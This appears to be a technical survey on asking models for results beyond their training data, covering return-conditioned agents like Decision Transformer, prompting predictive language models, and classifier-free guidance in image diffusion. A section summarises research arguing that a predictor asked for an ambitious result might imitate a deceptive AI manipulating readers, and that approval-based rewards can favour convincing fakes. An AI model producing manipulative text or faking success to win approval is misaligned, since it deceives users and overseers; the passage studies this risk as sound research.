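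Comparing answers with and without the line is the most informative part of the test. Running the version without the line twice shows how much the answers vary by chance, and only a difference larger than that counts as an effect of the instruction. The comparison may also show that a line is not worth keeping. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared coding agents with and without the standing instruction files that programmers write for them. The agents generally followed the files, ran more tests and explored more of the code, but did not complete significantly more tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the extra cost at roughly 20%. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends including only specific instructions that add to what the code already shows.

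Ordinary software can sometimes determine whether an instruction applies. For example, an email program can check whether a message is going to a friend or to a court, and leave the user's preference for emojis out of the prompt for the court message so that the model can't misapply it.

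## Asking for results better than any in the training data

Users can steer some agents (programs that choose actions in a game or other task) by giving them a target, such as a score. They can ask for a higher score than any in the training data.

### How a target score works

Chen, Lu and colleagues built the best-known agent of this kind in *Decision Transformer* (2021). They trained a network much like a small language model on records of play instead of text. Each step of a record lists the points still to come in that game, the situation on the screen and the move. The network learns to predict the move from the points still to come, the situation and the steps just before. When a user asks for 90 points, it picks a move as if 90 points were still to come. If the move earns 7 points, the software lowers the target to 83 and the network picks the next move. The agent copies the kinds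 of moves that went with the requested score in its training records, without estimating which moves are best.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on four Atari games, using 500,000 recorded steps of another program's play. For comparison, they trained the same network without a target, so that it only imitated the recorded play. They averaged the scores over three training runs.

| Game | Target | Target compared with the best recorded score | Score with the target | Score of the imitator |
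|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | About the same | 77 | 41 |
| Pong | 20 | About the same | 17 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | About 5 times as high | 1,129 | 969 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | About 5 times as high | 2,216 | 2,464 |

When Chen and colleagues varied the target score, higher targets generally brought higher scores, and in Pong the agent's scores matched the targets almost exactly. They also report that in Seaquest they could ask for a higher score than the best game in the training data, and conclude that the agent can sometimes go beyond that data.

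The Seaquest result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the target was five times the best recorded score, that best score was about 290, yet the imitation model reached 969 without a target. Imitation should not triple the best score in the data, so the recorded scores and the test scores may be on different scales. The target also raised the Seaquest score by only 17%. In Qbert it made no clear difference, because scores varied between runs by far more than the difference between having a target and not having one. The target helped much more in Breakout and Pong, where it was close to the best recorded score.

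In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that people generally set the target above the highest score theoretically possible to try to make the agent perform better. They also say that a target too high or too low makes it perform worse. In their own tests, they asked a simulated hopping robot for 7,200 points, twice the target that Chen and colleagues had based on expert performance.

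The results are hard to predict because training corrects the network only at targets that occur in the records and does not constrain what it does at much higher ones, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Rawat also simulated a shop selling perishable stock, with agents trained on old sales logs to set its prices. When the logs came from a sensible pricing rule, two target-steered agents and a plain imitator all earned 96% to 97% of the best possible return. When 90% of the pricing was random, the imitator still earned at least 95%, but the target-steered agents fell to 86%. Rawat attributes this drop to the logs having too few good examples to guide an agent with a high target.

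### When a high score was luck

A high target can also fail when the training data contain it. Suppose a safe action always scores 5, while a risky one scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The training data contain 500 plays of each action. Of the risky plays, 50 scored 10 and 450 scored 0.

| Score requested | Plays with that score | Action the agent takes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
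| 0 | 450 risky | Risky | 1 |
| 5 | 500 safe | Safe | 5 |
| 10 | 50 risky | Risky | 1 |
| 20 | None | Unconstrained by training | Between 1 and 5 |

Every play that scored 10 was a risky one, so an agent asked for 10 always takes the risk and earns 1 on average. Asking for 10 instead of 5 therefore lowers the average result from 5 to 1. More data would not help, because the plays that scored 10 would still all be risky. Rawat notes that a high target favors actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average. No play in the data scored 20, so when the agent is asked for 20, its choice depends on how its network happens to extend the pattern from lower scores.

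Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved when a target is safe to use. Assume unlimited data and a network that learns them perfectly. The agent then reaches a target reliably if, and only if, knowing the target reveals nothing about how chance events turned out:

P(next situation | history, target) = P(next situation | history)

In the gamble, the risky action pays out 10% of the time. Among plays that scored 10, it paid out every time, so the equation fails for a target of 10. The equation holds for a target of 5 because the safe action involves no chance.

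A modest target can also fail the test. In a gambling game that Paster and colleagues designed, a safe action always paid 1 point, while one of the gambles sometimes paid 1 but lost 2.5 on average. An agent asked for 1 point would take that gamble a third of the time, averaging −0.17. In their experiments, the agent did not average above zero with any target.

The same weakness appeared in a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. With its best target, the agent won 57% of games. Increasing the training data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, made no difference. For Connect Four against a partly random opponent, the paper gives the agent's best average score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1.

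The proposed remedy, ESPER, relabels the data. It sorts the recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group does not help predict the chance events in it, then replaces each game's score with its group's average. In the gamble, safe plays would keep the label 5 and all risky plays would get the label 1, so no record would carry a 10 that could lead the agent to gamble. ESPER won 81% of games of 2048 and averaged 0.99 in Connect Four. However, it needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and a target above every group's average is still outside the data.

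### Combining good fragments

Even when chance plays no part, an agent might need to join the good part of one recorded game to the good part of another. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that agents steered by a target can fail to do this, even in a deterministic world with data that include every action in every relevant situation.

Their example has two steps. At each step, one action pays 0 and the other pays 1, so the best total is 2. The data contain two games:

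| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Game B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A person could see that the first half of game B and the second half of game A make a perfect game, but the agent learns only which moves went with which totals. Both opening moves went with a total of 1, so it learns to play each half the time. No move in the data went with a total of 2. If the agent, when asked for 2, treats the unfamiliar target as a mixture of familiar ones, as the proof assumes, it opens with the worthless move half the time.

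A second proof drops that assumption for agents whose only inputs are the current situation and the remaining target. Zhou and colleagues built two worlds that reward different moves but produce identical training data when each step is recorded only as the situation, the points still to come and the move. An agent trained on those data cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it must fall at least half a point short of the best total in one of them.

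Both proofs show that these agents fail in some environments, but not that they fail in all of them, and Chen and colleagues had already found an exception. They trained a network on 1,000 random walks through a small graph, then used it to look for short routes to a goal. The routes were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them joined pieces of different walks. The software chose the target by tilting the network's forecast of achievable route lengths toward short ones, instead of using a fixed target, so the target stayed within what the network forecast as achievable.

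In harder tests, the Decision Transformer could not combine parts of different recordings. Zhou and colleagues recorded a ball taking a long detour through a maze to the goal, and also taking only the first part of a shortcut. The best recorded score was 71.8, and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. On three robot tasks, where some recordings showed only the first half of the job and others only the second, it never succeeded.

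Their own method trains a network to predict how the environment responds to actions, simulates many new attempts, and keeps those with a predicted score above the best in the data. An agent trained on these attempts averaged 91.5 in the maze and succeeded 48% to 68% of the time on the robot tasks. It does better than the recordings because the method generates better examples before setting a high target score. Much of the combining needs no target. On one robot task, a plain imitator succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the full method.

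### What most likely explains an improbable text

In the gamble, the agent is asked for a high score and reproduces the circumstances that usually lie behind one, which are a risky action and good luck. A language model asked for a brilliant document might likewise reproduce whatever usually lies behind text that looks brilliant. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, developed this idea into a general argument:

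1. Training a capable model to predict text gives it a representation of the world, and of how events in the world end up as text in its training data.
2. A prompt gives such a model evidence that a certain text exists. It cannot make what the text describes true. The model continues the text according to the circumstances most likely to have produced it.
3. If the text describes something very improbable, the likeliest circumstances may not be the ones the user had in mind. The text could be fiction or an April Fools' joke. It could also be a prompt that somebody wrote to get an answer out of a model, or the work of another AI.
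4. A more ambitious request makes it less likely that a human expert wrote the text, but hardly less likely that a very capable AI did.

If all four premises hold, a model asked for a sufficiently ambitious result will stop imitating human experts and start imitating something else. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last premise with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer.

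This invented example compares the explanations. Suppose a prompt opens by announcing a drug that reverses aging, and 1,000 documents in the model's learned distribution open the same way. The table's second column counts how many of them also describe three independent replications. The third column gives the same count, assuming that AI authors fake replications as often as real discoverers report them.

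| Source of the document | Announcement only | With replications | With replications that AIs can fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real discovery | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Fiction | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Hoax or honest mistake | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Text by an AI | 250 | 10 | 200 |
| Probability that the discovery is real | 5% | 68% | 16% |

Given only the announcement, the model would continue with the text of a hoax or mistake half the time. Adding details that a hoax rarely includes makes this much less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend it as the way to avoid fiction and parody. But it fails when a hoax's author can supply the same details.

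This is why they regard AI authorship as the serious case. Their main example is a request for a complete solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A good predictor might attribute a solution that appeared within a year to a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers, and would then output its best guess at the manipulative text. That guess could be dangerous even if the predictor were not superintelligent.

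Most of the remedies discussed in "Conditioning Predictive Models" have the same limit. A prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so that advanced AI is less likely to exist. But each such detail makes the whole scenario less probable, without changing the probability that a powerful AI already exists and has faked the evidence. Feeding the model's answers back as new prompts has a similar drawback, because a year's research that appears overnight is harder to explain than research that took a year. The paper eventually considers a much more modest rule: use conditioning only for work that people could plausibly have done.

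### Do models predict this way?

The first two premises describe an ideal predictor, and real models may not resemble one. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They are also unsure whether their account fits models further trained on human ratings.

The evidence consists of a few outputs from versions of GPT-3.5. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. This result fits the argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that technical reports tend to open with confident claims. In another test, the model wrote an article about the future of AI and then named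 its author as "an AI writer". It had been trained further to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

Other results count against the idea that the model is a careful predictor. A GPT-3.5 model, asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, accepted one about snow in New York in July. The researchers who ran this test also withdrew an example in which giving the document a future date had seemed to improve the answer, because further tests made them doubt that the effect was real.

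The failures in earlier sections often also have more mechanical causes. A model that says "Paris" despite a ban has presumably not concluded that the ban is a hoax. A network asked for a score of 20 in the gamble computes an output from an input that training never covered, rather than looking for the most likely explanation of a 20. The second premise is therefore most plausible for unusual conditions that still resemble things in the training data, and least plausible for the extreme conditions that worry Hubinger and colleagues most.

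### Results that no human text contained

Reinforcement learning challenges the argument in a different way, because it can avoid the main faults of agents that only copy records. It has a model try many answers and rewards those that turn out well. In the gamble, a learner that tried both actions repeatedly would find that the average reward is 1 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, and would settle on the latter. It could also discover the perfect two-step game by trying it.

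Models trained with reinforcement learning now produce results that no human had written down. "The Mathocalypse" (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture had been a major open question about how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A model trained only to predict human documents would most likely have produced a flawed attempt if asked for a proof, because no human text contained one.

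These proofs are compatible with describing such models in terms of conditioning. Korbak and Perez showed that a common form of reinforcement training amounts to a Bayesian update on the original model, and that result still holds. An answer with a probability of one in a billion has a surprisal of about 30 bits, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Prompting and reward training differ in what they condition the model on. A prompt such as "here is a correct proof" selects for text that would follow such a claim, most of which is wrong. Rewarding proofs that pass a checker selects for correct proofs, regardless of what kind of author would most likely have written them.

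Models can therefore sometimes go beyond human work without imitating a hoax or another AI, so the argument fails as a general rule. A weaker form of its second premise still holds, because describing a success in a prompt does not make the output a success, and an output can match the description by faking it. This applies most clearly to base models, which have had no training that rewards real success. The third premise has probably grown stronger since 2023, because training data now contain much more AI-written text. The danger that a model will imitate a manipulative AI remains a conjecture, since the GPT-3.5 outputs show at most that a model can attribute an article to an AI.

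Hubinger and colleagues considered machine-checkable proofs as a solution but thought them unlikely to help much, because people can't formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI. They underestimated how much such proofs would achieve in mathematics alone, but their reasoning still holds for a business strategy or a plan for making AI safe. Nobody can check either with a proof checker like Lean, and a reward based on human approval can favor a convincing fake over a sound but less impressive answer.

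## What stronger guidance does to a generated image

Raising the guidance scale w of an image generator pushes it beyond its training data, much as asking an agent for a score above any in its records does. At w = 1 the generator draws ordinary pictures that fit the prompt, and at higher settings it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the picture. A little exaggeration usually helps. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where guidance at w = 1.5 lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 9.62 to 2.27. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. At much higher settings the colors turn garish, the pictures grow alike and details break down.

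### Denoising and the score

A diffusion model turns noise into a picture through a series of small corrections. Each correction depends on the score, the gradient of log p_t(x), where x is the noisy picture and p_t is the distribution of pictures at noise level t. The score has one number for each number in the picture, and together these numbers give the direction in which a small change would raise the picture's probability fastest.

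The score is closely related to denoising:

score = (D(x) − x) / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and D(x) is the average of the clean pictures that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is. If a pixel has the value 0.9, its value in D(x) is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the score for that pixel is −0.4 / 0.04 = −10, so the next step lowers the pixel's value. A network that has learned to estimate the noise can compute D(x), and therefore the score.

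At high noise, D(x) is a blur of many pictures, and it sharpens into one as the noise shrinks. Following the score from pure noise down to no noise produces a sample from the learned distribution if the scores at every noise level belong to the same clean distribution with different amounts of noise added, but guidance breaks this condition.

### From classifier guidance to classifier-free guidance

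Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. As *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* explains, they trained a separate classifier to recognize a category c in noisy pictures and added its gradient to the score:

guided score = ∇ log p_t(x) + w ∇ log p_t(c | x)

The added term points toward pictures that the classifier would recognize more confidently. In 2022, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule, its gradient equals the score with the condition minus the score without it, and a single network can supply both. This is classifier-free guidance, which nearly all text-to-image systems now use:

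s_w(x) = s_u(x) + w [s_c(x) − s_u(x)]

The conditional score s_c uses the prompt, and the unconditional score s_u uses an empty one. Setting the guidance weight w to 0 gives s_u, which ignores the prompt, and setting it to 1 gives s_c. At w = 7.5, a common setting, the software adds 6.5 times the difference s_c − s_u to s_c.

### Why guidance does not produce the tilted distribution

At any single noise level, s_w is exactly the score of p_t(x) × p_t(c | x)ʷ, which is the noisy distribution tilted by the power w. However, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that the finished pictures do not follow the tilted distribution of clean pictures. Sampling that distribution requires the scores obtained by tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise. Guidance uses the scores obtained by adding noise first and then tilting, which are different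 because the two operations do not commute.

To see why, suppose a picture is a single number, the darkness of a swan. White swans have a darkness of −2 or −1, black swans have a darkness of 1 or 2, and all four values are equally common. In a clean picture, the darkness determines the swan's color, so p(black | x) is 1 for both black-swan values, and tilting toward "black" leaves them equally common.

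After adding noise with a standard deviation of 2, a noisy swan at 1 has a 67% chance of having started out black, and one at 2 has an 80% chance. Compared with ordinary conditioning, guidance at w = 11 multiplies the weight of each position by the tenth power of that chance. This favors 2 over 1 by an extra factor of about 6, although a clean swan at either position is certainly black. The push disappears once the noise is gone, but by then the sample has moved toward the darker swan.

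Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for the result when the sampler adds no fresh randomness along the way:

sampled density ∝ tilted density × exp(−½ w(w − 1) A(x))

A(x) is the squared difference between s_c and s_u, added up along the path that ends at x and weighted by the rate at which noise enters at each level. The exponent is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, so guidance is exact at those settings. When w is above 1, pictures become rarer if the two scores disagreed strongly along their paths. The multiplier w(w − 1) grows from 2 at w = 2 to 110 at w = 11.

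One test of the formula used ten points around a circle, where the condition made four neighboring points twice as likely as the other six. Exact tilting would keep those four equally common at any w. Under guidance, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common at w = 3, and 10% as often at w = 9. The two that became rare were at the ends of the group, next to the less likely points. The formula's predicted distribution was within a total variation distance of about 2% of the sampled one.

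Guidance also fits the prompt less efficiently than exact tilting, which Lu proved to be optimal. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) compared the two in an example with two overlapping categories. For a similar fit to the condition, guided samples had a higher KL divergence from the original data than exactly tilted ones. At w = 5, the guided samples formed clouds that were too narrow, and some landed where real data were very rare.

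### Two classes with a gap between them

Chidambaram and colleagues began with an example much like the swans. Points of one class fill a square on the right and points of the other fill a square on the left, with a gap between them. Every point's class is certain, so tilting toward the right-hand class changes nothing, whatever the power. Yet in their simulations, guided samples crowded toward the far edge of the right-hand square as w increased.

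They proved the same for two separate intervals on a line. When w is large enough, nearly all samples end up close to the end of the interval farthest from the other class. Guided samples therefore drift to the extremes of their class and lose diversity because they gather in the same place. The extreme points are the ones that least resemble the other class, but they are no more recognizable than the rest, since every point in the class was equally recognizable to begin with.

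The proof has little bearing on practical settings. Its explicit conditions hold only when w has more than 4,000 digits, and Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to find out how small w could be. The simulations are much better evidence that the drift happens at ordinary scales.

### Two classes that overlap

Their other example has two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1 and −1. In this case even exact tilting moves the samples, because a point at 3 belongs to the right-hand class more clearly than a point at 1. The peak of the tilted density is where

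x − 1 = 2(w − 1) / (1 + e²ˣ)

For w = 11 this gives x ≈ 1.68. Guidance moves the samples much farther. For these two curves, the whole guided process reduces to one equation:

dx/ds = w − (w − 1) tanh(s x)

The sample starts at a random x drawn from a standard bell curve, and s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished sample). The speed is w at the start, falls as x moves to the right, and levels off at about 1. Solving the equation numerically gives the last row of this table:

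| Method | Median sample | Samples above 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning (w = 1) | 1.0 | 1% |
| Exact tilting, w = 11 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Guidance, w = 11 | 3.7 | About 90% |

A typical guided sample is therefore one that the original class would produce less than once in a hundred draws.

The theorem for this example comes in two versions. The informal one puts nearly all samples beyond √(w − 1), or about 3.2 when w = 11. The fully proved one guarantees only √w/4, or about 0.83, which is less than the center of the original class. Both hold only when w exceeds an unspecified constant, and one step of the proof assumes w is above 100. The theorem does establish that the samples keep moving outward as w grows, at least in proportion to √w, and they can do so without limit because a bell curve has no edge.

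### Overshooting the data

In the example with two intervals, guided samples do not travel straight to the far edge. They swing past it and come back:

1. While the noisy sample could still belong to the wrong class, s_c and s_u differ a great deal. Guidance multiplies the difference, so the sample moves toward the right class at a speed that grows with w.
2. The push continues after the sample reaches the class, because a large w turns even a small remaining difference between the scores into a strong push. It fades only well beyond the class, where the two scores almost agree.
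3. Only the ordinary conditional score pulls it back, with a strength that does not depend on w. By the time the sample reaches the edge of the class, the process is nearly over, and it stays there.

This detour explains the third result. A network learns the score from noisy training pictures, and hardly any of them lie that far out, so it can be badly wrong there while its average error stays tiny. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any average error above zero, there is an example in which a large enough w leaves almost every sample outside the range of the data.

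In one constructed example, the network is perfect except in the far region, where it treats every sample as pure noise. A sample that enters this region stops moving and never returns. This happens even with unlimited numerical precision. The example proves that a low average error does not protect against strong guidance, but it provides little evidence of how often real networks fail, because this one was designed to fail.

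In simulations with the two squares, a large w sent some samples permanently off course, and the rest showed the predicted swing and return. A generator of handwritten digits showed the same swing, but one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many categories, did not, even at w = 25. Chidambaram and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet's categories are not cleanly separated. They also estimated the direction of movement from only 50 pictures from each side, so they could have missed the swing.

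With strong guidance, the generator produced ImageNet pictures with color values outside the data's range of 0 to 255. For pictures of tigers, w = 5 was the highest setting tested that kept every value in range. At higher settings, the software changed out-of-range values to the nearest limit, and visual oddities appeared. Changing the values this way also erases detail, because different values beyond the same limit become identical.

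### Pictures that grow alike

Jiang and Ma measured several effects together in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022. They made one picture for each of 1,000 captions and, to measure variety, 16 pictures for each of 100 captions.

| w | Color saturation (real photographs: 0.33) | Effective number of different pictures out of 16 | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 6.5 | 74 |
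| 7 | 0.26 | 5.4 | 68 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 5.2 | 69 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 72 |
| 19 | 0.43 | 5.4 | 75 |
| 23 | 0.47 | 5.7 | 82 |

Variety fell until w reached 11, then appeared to recover. Jiang and Ma warn that the recovery is probably an illusion, because distorted colors and broken textures also make pictures differ from one another.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains the loss of variety by dividing image generation into three stages. The paper assumes that the pictures fitting a prompt form several clusters, some more common than others.

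1. At high noise, the clusters blur together, and the score points toward their weighted average. Guidance strengthens this pull and moves its target to w times the average. The common clusters dominate the average, so most samples move into their territory.
2. At medium noise, the clusters separate, and each sample settles into the nearest one. Guidance is neutral here. A sample that has reached the territory of a rare cluster stays there whatever the value of w, but few samples have reached it.
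3. At low noise, guidance pulls the samples within each cluster closer together, so fine details become more alike.

Experiments with current generators support this account. Strong guidance early in the process reduced the variety of whole pictures. To test the last stage, the researchers started several runs from the same noise and disturbed each one slightly midway. Strong guidance late in the process made the runs converge on almost identical details.

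In this account, stronger guidance first removes the rare ways of satisfying the prompt. If a user asks for "a swan" and the model draws a black one 1% of the time, raising the guidance weight w should make black swans even rarer, because the prompt describes swans in general, and the typical swan is white. A user who wants an unusual version therefore has to name it in the prompt.

### Where the garish colors come from

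Oversaturated color is the best-studied flaw of strong guidance, and researchers have traced it to several causes that may overlap. Stable Diffusion and similar generators work on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into a picture, and one cause is the size of those numbers. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from 100 captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5. As the guidance strength w rose, the latents grew longer (length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers), and longer latents decoded into more saturated pictures.

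The growth follows from what guidance does to the estimate of the clean picture. If D_c is the estimate with the prompt and D_u the estimate without it, guidance replaces D_c with

D_w = D_c + (w − 1)(D_c − D_u)

At guidance scale w, guidance adds w − 1 times the prompt's contribution on top of the original. Jin, Xiao and colleagues proved that, for data made up of bell-shaped categories, guidance always pushes samples from an outer category farther outward than ordinary conditional sampling does from the same starting noise. An unusual subject could well be an outer category, and guidance would then distort it more than a common one, but they did not test this.

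The link between latent length and saturation is only a correlation. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) tests it more directly with autoguidance, a related method that contrasts the generator with a weaker version of itself instead of with an empty prompt. The researchers split the push at each position in the picture into a part that only lengthens or shortens the clean estimate and a part that changes its direction. The first part was 50–60% as long as the whole push. Removing it raised the w at which pictures became oversaturated from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3, so stretching causes some of the oversaturation, but not all of it.

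Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, tested which frequencies in the network's output cause oversaturation. At each step, they separated the output into low frequencies, which carry the layout and broad areas of color, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Without any high frequencies, the pictures lost detail but stayed oversaturated. They then removed the low frequencies only in places where these had barely changed since the previous step, and the colors became natural. Removing them where they had changed a lot did not help and sometimes ruined the picture.

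Song and Lai's explanation is that small, steady pushes add up, while fluctuating ones cancel. In an invented example, a pixel starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of ten steps adds 0.01 × w, where w is the guidance strength. The pixel ends at 0.6 when w = 1, but at 1.25 when w = 7.5, which is brighter than white. The evidence is mainly example pictures, and Song and Lai call the buildup only a possible root cause.

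Some of the damage comes from the software taking too large a step. Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, analyzed a simplified model in which a perfectly smooth guided process ends at D_c, a proper picture. If the software takes the whole distance in one step, it lands on the exaggerated estimate D_w. With several steps, it can still overshoot its target at each one. In Zhang's setup, avoiding this at w = 7.5 takes at least 74 steps. Jiang and Ma used only 8, so their saturation figures probably include a good deal of this error.

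More steps would not solve the whole problem, because Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the drift occurs even in a perfectly smooth process. None of these studies measured anatomical errors, so they do not explain why a generator might draw a hand with seven fingers.

### Guidance does make pictures easier to recognize

Li and Jiao (2025) proved a more favorable result in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*. Their theorem covers data of almost any shape, whereas the examples with squares and bell curves are very simple. They took the probability that a perfect classifier would assign to the intended category, and showed that guidance lowers the average of its reciprocal. A picture with a probability of 50% counts as 2 in this average and one with a probability of 1% counts as 100, so guidance lowers the average mainly by making very unconvincing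 pictures rarer or less bad.

The theorem applies to the average, not to each picture. Li and Jiao generated 20,000 ImageNet pictures at each of several values of the guidance strength w and scored them with a standard classifier. The average score improved as w rose, but at every tested value below w = 11, some guided pictures were less recognizable than their unguided counterparts.

Li and Jiao's result is compatible with the finding that guidance degrades samples, although they contrast the two. In the example with two squares, every point already has a classifier probability of 1, so their measure would not change as the samples piled up at the edge. In the example with two bell curves, the classifier becomes more confident the farther a sample drifts. The improvement that Li and Jiao proved is proportional at each moment to the squared difference between s_c and s_u, and so is the term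 in Jiang and Ma's formula that separates guidance from exact tilting. Guidance therefore improves recognition most where it departs most from the tilted distribution.

A score that is higher for recognizable subjects can keep rising after the pictures have begun to look wrong. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that most of the automatic scores it tested on Stable Diffusion XL increased as w rose from 5.5 to 20, a range in which pictures become visibly oversaturated. The exceptions were a measure of aesthetic quality and PickScore. Jiang and Ma, however, found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the match between picture and caption was best at w = 11 and declined slightly after that.

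### Guidance when the output is made of tokens

Diffusion can also generate text, molecules and proteins. In masked discrete diffusion, every token starts out hidden, and the model reveals them over time. A token cannot change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow. Guidance instead changes the rate at which a hidden position turns into each possible token:

guided rate = (rate without the condition)¹⁻ʷ × (rate with the condition)ʷ

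*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves this process exactly for outputs of one and two tokens, assuming a network that makes no errors. With one token, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly. If the requested category shares no tokens with any other, guidance has no effect at any guidance strength w, so the drift to the edge seen in the two squares does not occur. If it shares some, guidance moves probability from the shared tokens to the tokens that only the requested category uses, whose probabilities relative to one another stay the same.

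With two tokens, the output no longer matches the tilted distribution. Suppose half of all texts are about birds and read "black swan" or "white swan" equally often, while the other half read "black cat" or "black dog". No complete text belongs to both categories, so tilting toward birds would leave the two swans equally common. But the model may reveal the color first, and "white" is then stronger evidence of a bird than "black", which also describes the cats and dogs. If the model reveals "swan" first, the colors stay even because the category is already certain. Overall, applying the rule with w = 3 gives "black swan" only 36% of the time.

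Stronger guidance also makes the model fix tokens sooner. A study by He and colleagues found that the process approaches its final distribution at a rate that grows exponentially with w, so at high settings a hidden token is likely to be fixed almost at the start. The study's exact solutions cover at most two tokens, and the size of either effect in a text of ordinary length is unknown.

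## Choosing a guidance strength for an unlikely picture

An image generator may not draw an unusual subject even when the prompt names it. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) describes prompts for "a shrimp made of steel" and "a yawning orange" that produced pictures leaning toward an ordinary shrimp and orange. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which objects nearly always appear with their common attributes.

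This is reversion to the prior. The early steps of denoising contribute to it because common pictures dominate the network's estimate at high noise. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) add in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* that rare combinations hardly appear in the training data, so the network's score for them is unreliable.

Raising the guidance scale w strengthens the prompt by amplifying the whole difference between the generator's predictions with the prompt and with an empty one. For the steel shrimp, much of that difference may come from "shrimp", which the generator already draws well, rather than from "steel". A high w also distorts colors and shapes, whatever the subject.

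### Pictures that break ordinary rules

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 generators on 1,092 scenarios from the natural and social sciences. Each scenario has three prompts. The first follows the real world, the second changes a law of nature and describes the visible result, and the third makes the same change but leaves the generator to work out the result. In an invented example, the first prompt asks for ice in a glass of water, the second says the ice is denser than water and lies at the bottom, and the third says the ice is denser than water but not where it lies.

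A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, scored each result from 0 to 1. These are some of the scores from Gemini 3 Pro:

| Generator | Real-world prompt | Changed law, result described | Changed law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
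| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

When the prompt described an unusual result instead of an ordinary one, scores fell by 0.16 to 0.23 for the four closed generators and by 0.35 to 0.48 for the ten open ones. The scoring widens this gap somewhat because it hurts weak generators most: if a generator's real-world picture scored below 0.5, its other two pictures for that scenario counted as zero. The automatic judges also agreed less with people on the unusual pictures than on the whole set.

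Follow-up tests on the open generators suggest that improbability explains only part of the drop. When the prompt combined two things that rarely appear together, the average score was 0.85, compared with 0.97 for common pairs. In a test with simple symbols, the generators had to apply a stated rule, such as the direction of gravity. They averaged 0.38 with the real rule and 0.33 with an altered one, so they have trouble applying rules in general.

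Replacing the names of objects and attributes with descriptions raised the scores for described results by 0.01 to 0.09. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that familiar words lead models to draw familiar pictures, though the small gains suggest that wording is not the main problem. Having BAGEL reason before drawing raised its score on these results more, from 0.29 to 0.42.

### From too weak to distorted

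Lee and colleagues varied the guidance strength w for rare subjects in Stable Diffusion 3, using a method that blends two prompts. At w = 1 or 2, the pictures matched the prompt poorly and looked poor. At 9 or 10, they had artifacts and distorted structures. Lee and colleagues chose 7, which is also the generator's default. They show this comparison only in example pictures, so it gives a rough range rather than a measured optimum.

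The numbers don't carry over to other tasks. Lee and colleagues chose w = 20.5 for editing existing photographs. With w near 13.5, the edited image preserved the photograph but matched the new prompt only weakly, while values near 23.5 distorted the photograph's structure.

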